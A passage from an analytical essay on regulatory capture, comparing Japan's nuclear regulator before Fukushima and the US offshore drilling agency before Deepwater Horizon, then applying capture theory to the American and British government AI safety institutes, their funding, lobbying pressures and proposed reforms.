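New rules could interrupt the running of TEPCO's plants and weaken its position in lawsuits, so the company opposed them aggressively and used the federation to draw out negotiations. The inquiry judged that the regulators knew too little to stand up to the companies. It said their lack of expertise "resulted in 'regulatory capture,'" and that they left operators to adopt safety measures voluntarily.

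### Which mechanism fits the Japanese evidence?

NISA's silence about the tsunami risk resembles the agency's silence in Laffont and Tirole's model. NISA had learned something that would have cost the firm money, and neither the Diet nor the public heard about it. But the inquiry's case doesn't depend on any payment. Retired ministry officials had long taken jobs at power companies, a practice called *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), but nobody has shown that a particular official kept quiet about tsunamis in return for a job. In a passage that beSpacific's *Report* reproduces, the inquiry blames organizational and regulatory systems rather than any individual's competence.

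The evidence is strongest for soft capture, in which the regulator depends on the industry's knowledge, combined with organized lobbying. The federation's campaign against new rules is also evidence of the action and intent that Carpenter and Moss find missing from most allegations of capture.

NISA's place inside the ministry is a limited explanation, because the government created NISA in 2001, about a decade after the decision on station blackouts, and a body outside the ministry made that decision. Separating the regulator from the promoter would not have helped much if the regulator still had to ask the companies for its arguments.

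The regulators' concern for their reputation is a serious rival explanation. They had approved these plants and assured the public that they were safe, so a strict new rule would have suggested they had been wrong. Because the evidence on tsunamis would have embarrassed the regulators and cost TEPCO money, both explanations predict that NISA would keep it quiet.

World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reports another explanation from the inquiry's chairman, who singled out no organization and blamed Japanese culture itself. If a national habit of obedience caused the accident, then the industry's influence mattered less. But culture can't explain why the Onagawa nuclear plant survived even though it was closer to the earthquake. Its owner had built it almost 15 meters above sea level, while the damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi stood at about 10. NISA regulated both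 plants, so its weakness allowed TEPCO to neglect the danger but didn't force it to.

International House of Japan's *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), a ten-year review of a separate, private investigation, finds similar failures of risk assessment and leadership in Japan's response to COVID-19, when a different party was in power. No power company stood to gain from a poor pandemic response, which suggests that the Japanese state handles crises badly for reasons unrelated to capture. This is stronger evidence about the emergency response in 2011 than about the rules written beforehand.

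It is also uncertain whether a tougher regulator would have prevented the flood. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the government did not owe damages to people who had fled the area. The majority reasoned that a seawall built to the estimates available before the accident would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami. One judge dissented, arguing that NISA could also have required watertight equipment rooms. If the majority was right, the industry may have captured its regulator without that capture causing the disaster.

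### One agency for leasing, revenue and safety

The Deepwater Horizon was completing an exploratory well, called Macondo, for the oil company BP when it exploded on April 20, 2010. The explosion killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated the rig. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and enforced safety rules.

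President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill to investigate the spill. Its *Final Report* (2011) traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, but also criticized the regulator. The commission's co-chairman Bob Graham, quoted in ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, said that the conflict between the regulator's duties "consistently led to revenue trumping safety."

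A conflict of this kind can favor the industry even if the industry does nothing to influence the agency. Suppose stricter equipment tests would delay drilling and cost the government $20 million a year in revenue, but would lower the yearly chance of a $40 billion spill by 0.1 percentage points. The tests would save an average of $40 million a year in spill costs, so the agency should require them. But officials whose superiors judge them by revenue will be tempted to skip the tests, because the lost revenue appears in the budget and the avoided spill costs don't.

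The agency also had fewer resources as its work became harder. The National Commission found that the agency's budget reached its lowest point in 1996, just as deepwater development was expanding. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), the number of producing deepwater wells rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, and the agency had about 60 inspectors for the whole Gulf.

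After the spill, the Interior Department's inspector general led a team that interviewed more than 140 employees and surveyed nearly 400. The resulting report, Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010), describes very different inspection programs in the agency's two main regions:

| | Gulf of Mexico | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | More than 3,000 | 23 |
| Inspectors | 55 | 5 |
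| Facilities per inspector | About 55 | About 5 |
| Share of inspections that were unannounced, 2009 | Less than 3% | 92% |

Both regions belonged to the same agency and had the same mix of duties, so the conflict between revenue and safety can't by itself explain the difference. Part of the difference had innocent causes, since Coast Guard security rules required a day's notice at some Gulf facilities and helicopter pilots had to call ahead before landing. But the inspector general also found documents, including a 2007 official policy, indicating special notice arrangements with certain companies, and these are harder to excuse.

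Announced inspections made problems easier to hide. Some operators stopped work until the inspector had left the platform. In the Gulf, some also went "engineer shopping," calling one district office after another until an engineer approved their request. In one case, the New Orleans office told an operator to wait, and the operator got its approval from the Houma office instead.

One in five of the drilling permits that the Gulf office had approved since 2005 included at least one exception to the rules. Several exceptions let companies test a well's blind shear rams, the blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency, every 14 days instead of every 7. The inspector general couldn't tell whether companies needed the longer interval or just found it convenient, because they often gave no justification.

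The agency's engineers were overworked. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify wells rose by 71% between 2005 and 2009, largely because hurricanes damaged wells or made owners want to plug them, and the backlog reached two months. The inspector general found no evidence that this workload had led to improper approvals. But the National Commission found that four days before the explosion, the agency took less than 90 minutes to approve BP's revised plan for temporarily closing the Macondo well.

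### Standards the industry wrote

The agency based many of its rules on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for the oil industry. The National Commission judged that these standards were increasingly set low enough for almost every company to meet, and that their weaknesses had undermined federal regulation as a whole.

The agency's staff were poorly equipped to write better rules. William Reilly, the National Commission's other co-chairman, told a hearing that regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). The industry paid petroleum engineers far more than the government did, and inspectors had no formal training program. This is good evidence for soft capture and for McCarty's argument that complexity favors the firm.

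Lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. In 1991 the agency proposed that companies adopt a systematic safety and environmental management program. Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* quotes the National Commission's finding that industry and skeptical agency appointees took turns delaying and blocking the proposal. It was still unfinished when the spill happened nearly 20 years later. This is the strongest evidence of corrosive capture in the American record, because the agency's staff knew what they wanted and companies worked to prevent it. The appointees' role could also have been political override, if they acted on their own beliefs or the president's rather than for the industry.

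### Gifts and job talks in Louisiana

The best-known findings concern the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. An anonymous letter in 2008 alleged that its staff took gifts from oil and gas companies. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) found that such gifts had been widespread there, including lunches, hunting and fishing trips, and entry to shooting contests. In 2005 two inspectors flew to a college football game in Atlanta on a private plane with a manager from an offshore production company. From 2005 to 2009, only one employee in the Gulf region declared any gifts, although all employees there had received annual ethics training.

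In 2008 another inspector carried out four inspections on platforms run by the Island Operating Company while negotiating for a job there, which he later took. This is the conflict of interest that revolving-door models describe, but showing that he was lenient would require comparing his findings with those of other inspectors on the same platforms. The company did stand to gain from leniency, since platform owners who hired it had paid $572,500 in fines over about five years, and production companies used the agency's awards for having few violations in their marketing.

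One email exchange suggests that friendship mattered more than gifts. An inspector told an oil company employee that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway." If this was true, he would have been lenient without the gifts. He worked in the Louisiana office that Kwak cited for its inspectors' close ties to oil workers. The inspector later denied ever receiving a gift in exchange for neglecting his duties, and federal prosecutors declined to bring a case.

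The gifts declined sharply after January 2007, when the agency fired a supervisor in New Orleans for accepting a gift from a drilling contractor. He later pleaded guilty to failing to disclose gifts. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the dismissal raised the transfer cost. This should have made inspectors stricter if they had been lenient because of gifts, but not much stricter if the cause was friendship. Comparing violation records from before and after 2007 could show which explanation is right.

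None of this connects gifts to the Macondo well. The misconduct in Lake Charles mostly took place before 2007 and involved companies that operated production platforms, not BP's drilling rig. The agency's most notorious scandal had even less to do with safety, because it involved a Colorado program that accepted oil and gas from companies in place of cash royalties and did not inspect rigs. Interior Department Office of Inspector General (2008) investigated allegations that the program's director had taken gifts from the industry and done outside work that conflicted with his job.

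### Was the agency following orders?

Christopher Carrigan disputes the usual reading of the American case in his chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. As Moss and Carpenter summarize it, he accepts that special interests influenced the agency, but argues that voters and elected legislators also pushed it toward the industry and gave it aims that could conflict.

Much in the public record supports the argument that an agency that issued leases quickly was doing what both parties had asked for. The law that governs offshore drilling calls for "expeditious and orderly development" of the seabed, subject to environmental safeguards. In 1995 Congress reduced royalties on deepwater oil to encourage drilling. In 2008, when gasoline cost $4 a gallon, President Bush and Congress ended long-standing bans on drilling off much of the coast. President Obama proposed opening more areas three weeks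 before the explosion.

By Carpenter's statutory standard, much of the agency's enthusiasm for drilling was therefore not capture. But the same law required the agency to inspect every facility at least once a year and to make periodic unannounced inspections. It did not complete the annual inspections and almost never made unannounced ones in the Gulf. Congress bears some of the blame because it controlled the budget. Undeclared gifts or special notice arrangements are much harder to attribute to the wishes of voters.

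Carrigan's argument also does not explain why politicians wanted so much drilling. Some were responding to voters who wanted cheap fuel and jobs, especially on the Gulf Coast. Others may have been responding to the oil industry's campaign contributions and lobbying. In that case, as in Stigler's theory, the industry would have influenced the principal (the politicians) instead of the supervisor (the agency), and reforming the agency would do little good.

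A similar doubt applies to Japan. Its governments had promoted nuclear power for decades because the country has little fuel of its own. When NISA avoided shutting down reactors, it may have been serving national energy policy as well as TEPCO. That policy explains the reluctance to close plants better than it explains NISA's failure to keep records of what it had told the company.

### The trouble with learning from disasters

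People study these two agencies because disasters happened at facilities they regulated. Regulators whose plants run normally don't receive 900 hours of hearings, so it is difficult to say how unusual the failings were.

Suppose that one regulator in five is captured, and that a captured regulator is twice as likely to have a disaster in its industry. After a disaster, the chance that the regulator was captured rises from 20% to 33%, so it probably was not captured. Suppose investigators then find that its staff took gifts from the industry. If a thorough search would find such gifts at 90% of captured agencies and 50% of the others, the chance rises only to 47%. These numbers are invented. We don't know the real ones because governments seldom send dozens of investigators into an agency whose industry has had no accident.

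Hindsight also changes how people read old documents and answer interview questions. A warning about tsunamis stands out in the files after a tsunami, but before 2011 it was one of many warnings about earthquakes, fires, terrorism and human error, and someone had to decide which deserved money first. The inspector general's team questioned employees in the summer of 2010, when everyone knew what had gone wrong and many had reason to say they had wanted stricter inspections all along.

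Some of the evidence doesn't have this problem. The inspector general had finished the Lake Charles investigation by March 31, 2010, three weeks before the explosion. Industry had been resisting the safety management rule since the 1990s. Weaver, in the *Houston Journal of International Law*, cites a comparison that doesn't depend on a single accident. From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked in offshore oil and gas were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. The National Commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation.

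Even this comparison is imperfect evidence about blowouts. The National Commission itself distinguishes occupational safety, such as preventing falls and crane accidents, from process safety, controlling the risks of the whole operation. A company can be good at the first but bad at process safety. Near misses, such as wells that crews briefly lost control of, would be better evidence, and researchers could compare them across agencies that have never had a disaster.

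### What became of the reforms?

The Interior Department abolished the Minerals Management Service after the spill. According to the department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*, a May 2010 order divided the agency's work among three bodies responsible for leasing, safety and revenue. By late 2011 these were the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue. The department also made the long-delayed safety management program compulsory. Graham and Reilly thought the separation didn't go far enough, because the leasing and safety bodies still reported to the same senior official. The National Commission had called for a regulator with "political autonomy" and technical expertise.

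On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order combining the leasing and safety agencies in a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The officials who lease the seabed and those who inspect what companies do there again have the same chief, although the merger leaves out the old agency's revenue office. By November, the new agency had completed its first sale of a seabed mining lease (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre*).

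The Interior Department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* gives better coordination and less duplication as the reasons for the merger, and promises that existing requirements will remain in force. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), says the merger is a long-discussed attempt at efficiency and not a response to pressure from the oil industry. Democrats in Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate. Their letter, described in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* from Rep. Jared Huffman's office, warns that the merger may remove the barrier between development and safety, and objects to a proposed 20% cut in staff. The cut may matter more than the merger, because the old agency had too few inspectors for its workload. If inspections become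 weaker, it will be hard to tell which of the two changes was responsible.

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the industry ministry and can make existing plants meet new standards. A 2023 law partly reversed that separation by moving decisions about how long reactors may operate to the ministry, although the authority still judges whether reactors are safe.

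The authority has been willing to impose large costs on power companies. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and it lifted the ban only at the end of 2023. TEPCO restarted a reactor there in January 2026, the company's first restart since the accident. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart, its first refusal under the post-Fukushima rules, because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath. That decision would be hard to explain if the industry had captured the authority.

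During the Tsuruga review, the authority found that the plant's owner had rewritten descriptions of rock samples. After receiving a tip, it also looked into the earthquake data for Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant. In January 2026, the company admitted that it might have selected those data improperly, and the authority suspended its review of the plant. The authority is far more independent than NISA was, but it still relies on power companies for much of the evidence it uses to judge them.

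## What do the models predict for government AI safety institutes?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, usually with access that developers grant voluntarily. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISSI (formerly CAISI). They don't set prices, but they share the most important feature of the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model, since they learn things about an industry that the politicians who oversee them can't see.

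| In the model | In AI testing |
|---|---|
| Principal | Ministers, or the president and Congress |
| Supervisor | The institute |
| Agent | The company that develops the AI model |
| The firm's hidden type | How dangerous the AI model is, and how expensive it would be to make safe |
| Hard evidence | A test result that others can reproduce, such as a record of the AI model breaking into a test network |
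| Stake | What the developer would lose if the institute reported a danger |

A developer would pay an institute to stay silent only if the institute had found a danger in the developer's AI model. The institute is therefore more like the experts in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, who look for dangers in new products, than like a regulator of electricity prices.

Suppose a new AI model will earn its developer $10 million a day, and fixing a danger would delay its release by 30 days. If the institute can block the release, the developer's stake in a report of the danger is $300 million. If the institute can only publish the report, it has influence only through people who act on it, so the stake depends on how likely they are to force a delay. With a 5% chance that ministers, customers or insurers force the same 30-day delay, the stake is $15 million. If the institute shows its findings only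 to the developer, the stake is zero, and the developer has received free safety testing.

Six predictions follow from this.

### 1. Capture becomes more likely once test results decide releases

In the example, the power to block a release makes the institute's silence 20 times as valuable to the developer. If half of what a developer spends on favors is wasted, the government would need a $150 million reward to outbid it, compared with $7.5 million when the institute can only publish. No legislature will pay officials $150 million for a test result. A developer would also struggle to deliver a favor that large, though a job with shares could be worth a lot. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each.

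American legislators are making AI evaluation more consequential, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state designate independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. An Illinois law requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months, and a separate draft bill would make CAISI the main licensor of evaluators. Because a license is valuable to the firm that receives it, CAISI would then make a second kind of decision that firms have reason to influence.

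If the prediction is right, an institute's reports should become milder than those of outside testers once its results start to determine which AI systems are released. The prediction fails if outsiders can easily repeat the tests, because hiding a result would achieve little. It also fails if developers expect to pay for any harm, since they would want to delay a dangerous release anyway. Legislators may also foresee the problem and impose stricter safeguards, in which case the reports would not become milder.

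### 2. The risk is greater when developers are few and well organized

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so each gains enough from a favorable rule to pay for lobbying by itself. When the issue is a finding about one company's product, that company acts alone regardless of the industry's size. But a small industry still makes the institute more vulnerable to capture, because the institute's staff have few likely employers and it can't easily replace a company that withdraws access to its models.

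Developers are spending more on lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. The growth comes mainly from the newer companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

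Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, but these donors want opposite things. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) explains that one network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, while Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million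 to Public First itself.

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress. In the Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. The race shows that there is also money behind stricter rules, though much of it comes from a developer and not from the public. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group for AI safety, was therefore wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

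Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that an interest group's power depends on its money, public sympathy for it, and the number and location of the votes it commands. The AI industry has little public sympathy despite its spending. According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, and most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where spending can still win a legislator's gratitude.

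All this spending is aimed at politicians, so it is better evidence about which powers an institute will receive than about whether its staff will hide findings. The prediction fails if developers' interests are so opposed that they limit each other's influence.

### 3. Voluntary access leads to softer findings

Suppose one new AI model in four has a danger that the institute would find. If a report costs the developer $15 million, allowing the test costs it $3.75 million on average. Early warning of problems and goodwill from ministers may be worth that much. If the same test could block a release, allowing the test would cost $75 million on average, and most developers would refuse. A government will therefore find it hard to keep testing voluntary while attaching serious consequences to the results. An institute can keep developers willing to be tested by reporting less, and as shown earlier,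 even officials who care only about the public may choose to report less.

A developer can refuse to give a safety institute access with few consequences. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), when a company denies the British institute access before a release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Private testers also depend on developers for access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that they may avoid findings that could lead to their losing it. A developer can also cooperate in name only. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting access to details of their AI models and allowing very little time for tests.

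Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer a good test of this prediction because the institute needs no permission to examine them. If voluntary access softens findings, reports on these models should be harsher than reports on closed models with similar faults. The comparison would be misleading if the open models came mostly from a rival country, which the institute might have other reasons to criticize. The prediction fails where refusals to grant access are public and customers punish developers for them, or where the government buys so much AI that developers won't risk offending it.

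### 4. Small budgets lead institutes to rely on developers' own tests

An AI institute with little money can rely on the developer's tests and repeat their conclusions. This is what Agrell and Gautier call soft capture, and it requires no favor from the developer. The developer also holds the data and usage logs that an independent test would need. Even a capable institute can fall behind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the British institute has documented AI capabilities that exceed its own evaluators' expertise.

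A bigger budget would reduce this reliance but give the institute more findings it could hide. If one AI model in four is dangerous, an institute that catches 20% of the dangerous models has a finding worth suppressing in one test out of 20, and an institute that catches 80% has one in one test out of five. More money for testing should therefore come with more protection for the testers.

Researchers could check how much of each report rests on the institute's own experiments, and whether that share changes after a budget cut. The prediction fails if the institute can run enough independent tests to make a developer fear being caught in an error. Relying heavily on the developer's tests may also be sensible if they are honest and better than any the government could run.

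### 5. Groups that want findings published must act as watchdogs

Safety campaigners, businesses that use AI and rival developers may want the institute to report a danger. Like the firm's customers in Laffont and Tirole's model, they gain nothing from a secret deal. They can influence the outcome by running their own tests, protecting whistleblowers, suing or asking legislators why a report is missing.

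This changes if a developer may release an AI model only after the institute has proved it safe. The developer then wants the institute to report what it knows, and groups that want slower AI development gain if it stays silent, like the residents near Laffont and Tirole's polluting factory. Such a rule would reduce the risk of capture by developers but create a risk of capture by their opponents. In practice, the risk from opponents is probably small, because an institute can rarely prove that an AI model is safe.

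The prediction fails if a group can offer the institute an exchange other than secrecy for secrecy, such as public praise in return for a frank report. Officials who care about their reputation may respond to such praise.

### 6. Governments will prefer fixed thresholds to expert judgment

A government that can't be sure an institute will report honestly can make its rules depend less on the institute's reports. For example, it could require the same safeguards for every AI model above a certain size, so that a developer gains nothing by influencing the testers. The theory predicts such rules most strongly where developers have the most to lose from an institute's findings. Hiriart and Martimort's model gives another reason for these rules, since an AI accident could cause more damage than the developer could pay for.

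The main drawback of thresholds, described in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), is that the most advanced AI models change so quickly that a threshold soon covers ordinary ones. Many thresholds also missed the first "reasoning" models, which developers improved through extra training after the initial stage. Ball would instead regulate the company, including all its AI models and internal practices. However, judging those practices requires the expert discretion that a threshold avoids.

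A threshold also moves lobbying to an earlier stage, when officials decide what to measure and where to set the cutoff. The prediction fails if AI changes too fast for any cutoff to last. Thresholds would be weak evidence for the theory, because legislators also like them for being simple to write and enforce.

### Where AI testing differs from the model

Laffont and Tirole's model assumes that the principal wants to know the truth, but a government that wants its own AI companies to beat foreign ones may not. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how developers use rivalry between countries to ask for lighter rules, offering voluntary cooperation in return. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that President Trump hosted a signing of a voluntary safety pact with technology executives in late September 2026. If ministers would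 rather see an AI model released early than learn of its dangers, they won't reward an institute for finding any. An institute that stays silent in public then looks captured, but it may be doing what ministers want. Its private reports would help to distinguish the two cases, because a captured institute hides the danger from ministers too, while an obedient one tells them and they do nothing.

The model also depends on hard evidence, which AI testing provides only in part. If an AI system breaks into a test network, anyone with access can repeat the test. A judgment that it would not deceive its users in some untested situation is soft information. Failing to find a danger is even weaker evidence, because a better tester might have found it. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a specific version and specific uses of an AI system, since small changes can alter its behavior.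 That limit also lets a developer dismiss an old finding by releasing a new version. Where evidence is soft, an institute could also exaggerate a danger to extract favors, which the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model can't do.

The regulated firm in the model always knows its type, but an AI developer may not know how dangerous its own product is. It may learn of a danger only when the institute finds it, or when millions of people start using the product. Callander thinks most learning about AI's effects on society happens this way. A developer that doesn't know of a danger has less to hide at first, but it may also prefer not to look for one.

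The model also has only one firm, while real developers have opposed interests. A company would like the institute to publish a rival's failures and may have the expertise to find them. Callander hopes that a politically divided industry will reveal more through its lobbying, but he also cites his work with Li, which finds that market competition makes it harder for policymakers to learn what companies know about potential harms. Both can be true, since a company may expose its rival's dangers while hiding its own. If every developer's product has the same flaw, none gains by pointing it out.

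### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

An institute might go easy on developers, but Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) warns of another danger, that powerful organizations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. It argues that AI safety has enormous potential for this kind of capture. R Street Institute makes a similar argument by comparing AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists," which is named after American laws against selling alcohol. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because the laws shut down their legal competitors.

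A compulsory audit that costs $2 million would take 0.01% of revenue from a developer with $20 billion a year, but a fifth of revenue from a start-up with $10 million. The large developer gains if the rule keeps even one serious rival out. An institute could report every result honestly and still cause this harm if its tests suit the largest companies' methods. Callander adds that later entrants may copy the leaders' technology to avoid standards written against them, leaving other and perhaps safer approaches untried.

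Metcalf's argument is strongest against rules that cover everyone. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act apply only to large developers, so they burden the companies that, under this argument, should benefit. A growing company might still stay below the threshold to avoid an audit.

Political spending gives the argument mixed support. Anthropic, a leading developer, backs stricter rules, as one would expect if such rules protected the leaders. Andreessen and Horowitz, who invest in start-ups, oppose stricter rules, which also fits. But OpenAI is a leading developer too, and its president is one of the largest donors to the side that wants light regulation. Some people at Anthropic may also support safety rules because they believe AI is dangerous.

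Experts seem to worry more about weak rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 of them, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or an overemphasis on certain goals. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the policy agenda, and nine mentioned their control of information. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) proposes avoiding both dangers by relying on general laws, such as those on negligence and fraud, because rules written for a particular technology tend to entrench its largest companies. This leaves less for an industry to capture, but courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

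### Which reform addresses which mechanism?

Reformers disagree mainly about who should choose the testers and what should happen to a developer that refuses.

| Proposal | Who picks the tester | What a developer loses by refusing | Influence it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The credibility of an independent audit | Auditors' wish to please the company that hires them |
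| Competing private bodies | The developer, from an authorized list | Protection from some lawsuits | Control over a single regulator |
| Industry standards body | The industry | Little | None, but it supplies cheap expertise |
| Compulsory government testing | The government | Permission to release | Soft findings in return for access |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from participating developers, and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would then have less reason to please a developer in the hope of being hired again. If the clearinghouse assigned auditors at random, researchers could also detect favoritism, as they did with patent examiners. But auditors could still hope for jobs at the companies they audit, and because participation is optional,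 the developers with the most to hide could stay out. The Federation argues that government should oversee private auditors partly because the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened the independence of federal agencies, but the same ruling could expose the clearinghouse to presidential pressure.

Ball would let government authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers would join voluntarily and in return be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, which makes refusing certification more expensive. But if the protection saves a developer $200 million, the certifier's approval is worth $200 million to it, which recreates the high stakes of the first prediction. Developers could also shop for the most lenient certifier, as offshore drillers shopped for engineers. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards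 to compete, but these depend on the government overseeing the certifiers well. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, also proposes regulatory markets, along with compulsory registration of the most advanced AI models. With registration, the government would at least know which of these models exist without relying on developers' voluntary cooperation.

An industry standards body would have the most expertise and the least independence. The American Petroleum Institute's weak drilling standards show the danger of that lack of independence. Such a body could usefully develop test methods if someone else decided what result was good enough.

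In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators will learn more than outsiders could, but working every day beside the people they judge makes what Kwak calls cultural capture more likely. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun. They propose separating the people who pay for evaluations from the people who do them, and having lawmakers decide which systems need independent testing. Their organizations work on AI evaluation and could gain from more demand for it, so legislators should also seek advice from outside the field.

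Compulsory testing is the most direct remedy for lenient findings, but developers have more at stake if the results decide which models are released. A government that adopts compulsory testing would need stronger limits on the jobs testers can take afterwards and a second team to repeat important tests. Callander gives a reason to create the power to compel testing early, before the industry is strong enough to prevent it. But an early law would rest on less knowledge of what to test for, so legislators might do better to establish the right of access now and leave the tests open to revision.

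## Does the record of the US and UK institutes fit the predictions?

The American and British governments each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and both institutes test models from the same few companies. By late 2026 the British institute was still publishing unflattering findings, while the American one had lost two directors within months and stopped publishing its reports on AI models. Since the companies are the same, comparing the institutes gives some idea of how much of the difference comes from the governments rather than the industry.

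### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department body best known for measurement standards. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, its initial budget was $10 million, and Elizabeth Kelly was appointed its first director in February 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At that time, its duties on NIST's website included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government.

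Elected officials and their appointees gave the institute these duties, so the duties aren't evidence of capture. But they require the institute to help the same companies it tests. The old offshore drilling agency had a similar conflict because it both leased the seabed and inspected the rigs.

Most of the institute's troubles date from 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Earlier that year, the administration had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company wouldn't let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful purpose."

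Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. The agreements cover tests before and after release and build on earlier partnerships the institute had renegotiated, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The administration didn't disclose the details, and later that month the department removed the section of its website describing the agreements.

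The public reports stopped in June. The main explanation comes from a *Wall Street Journal* story of June 9, based on unnamed sources and summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. According to the story, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the institute to pause its reports while the government carried out a new executive order. The directive came as concern grew that people could misuse advanced AI models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials were also in conflict over who should do the work, since some thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

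Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his departure as a resignation, and *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) notes that nobody gave a reason. In a letter, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cites reports that the White House forced out both Burns and Fall. NIST's director has been the institute's acting head since Fall left.

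In October, the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the official reason. In November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the new reporting line as informal. Critics told the AP they feared the institute would alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

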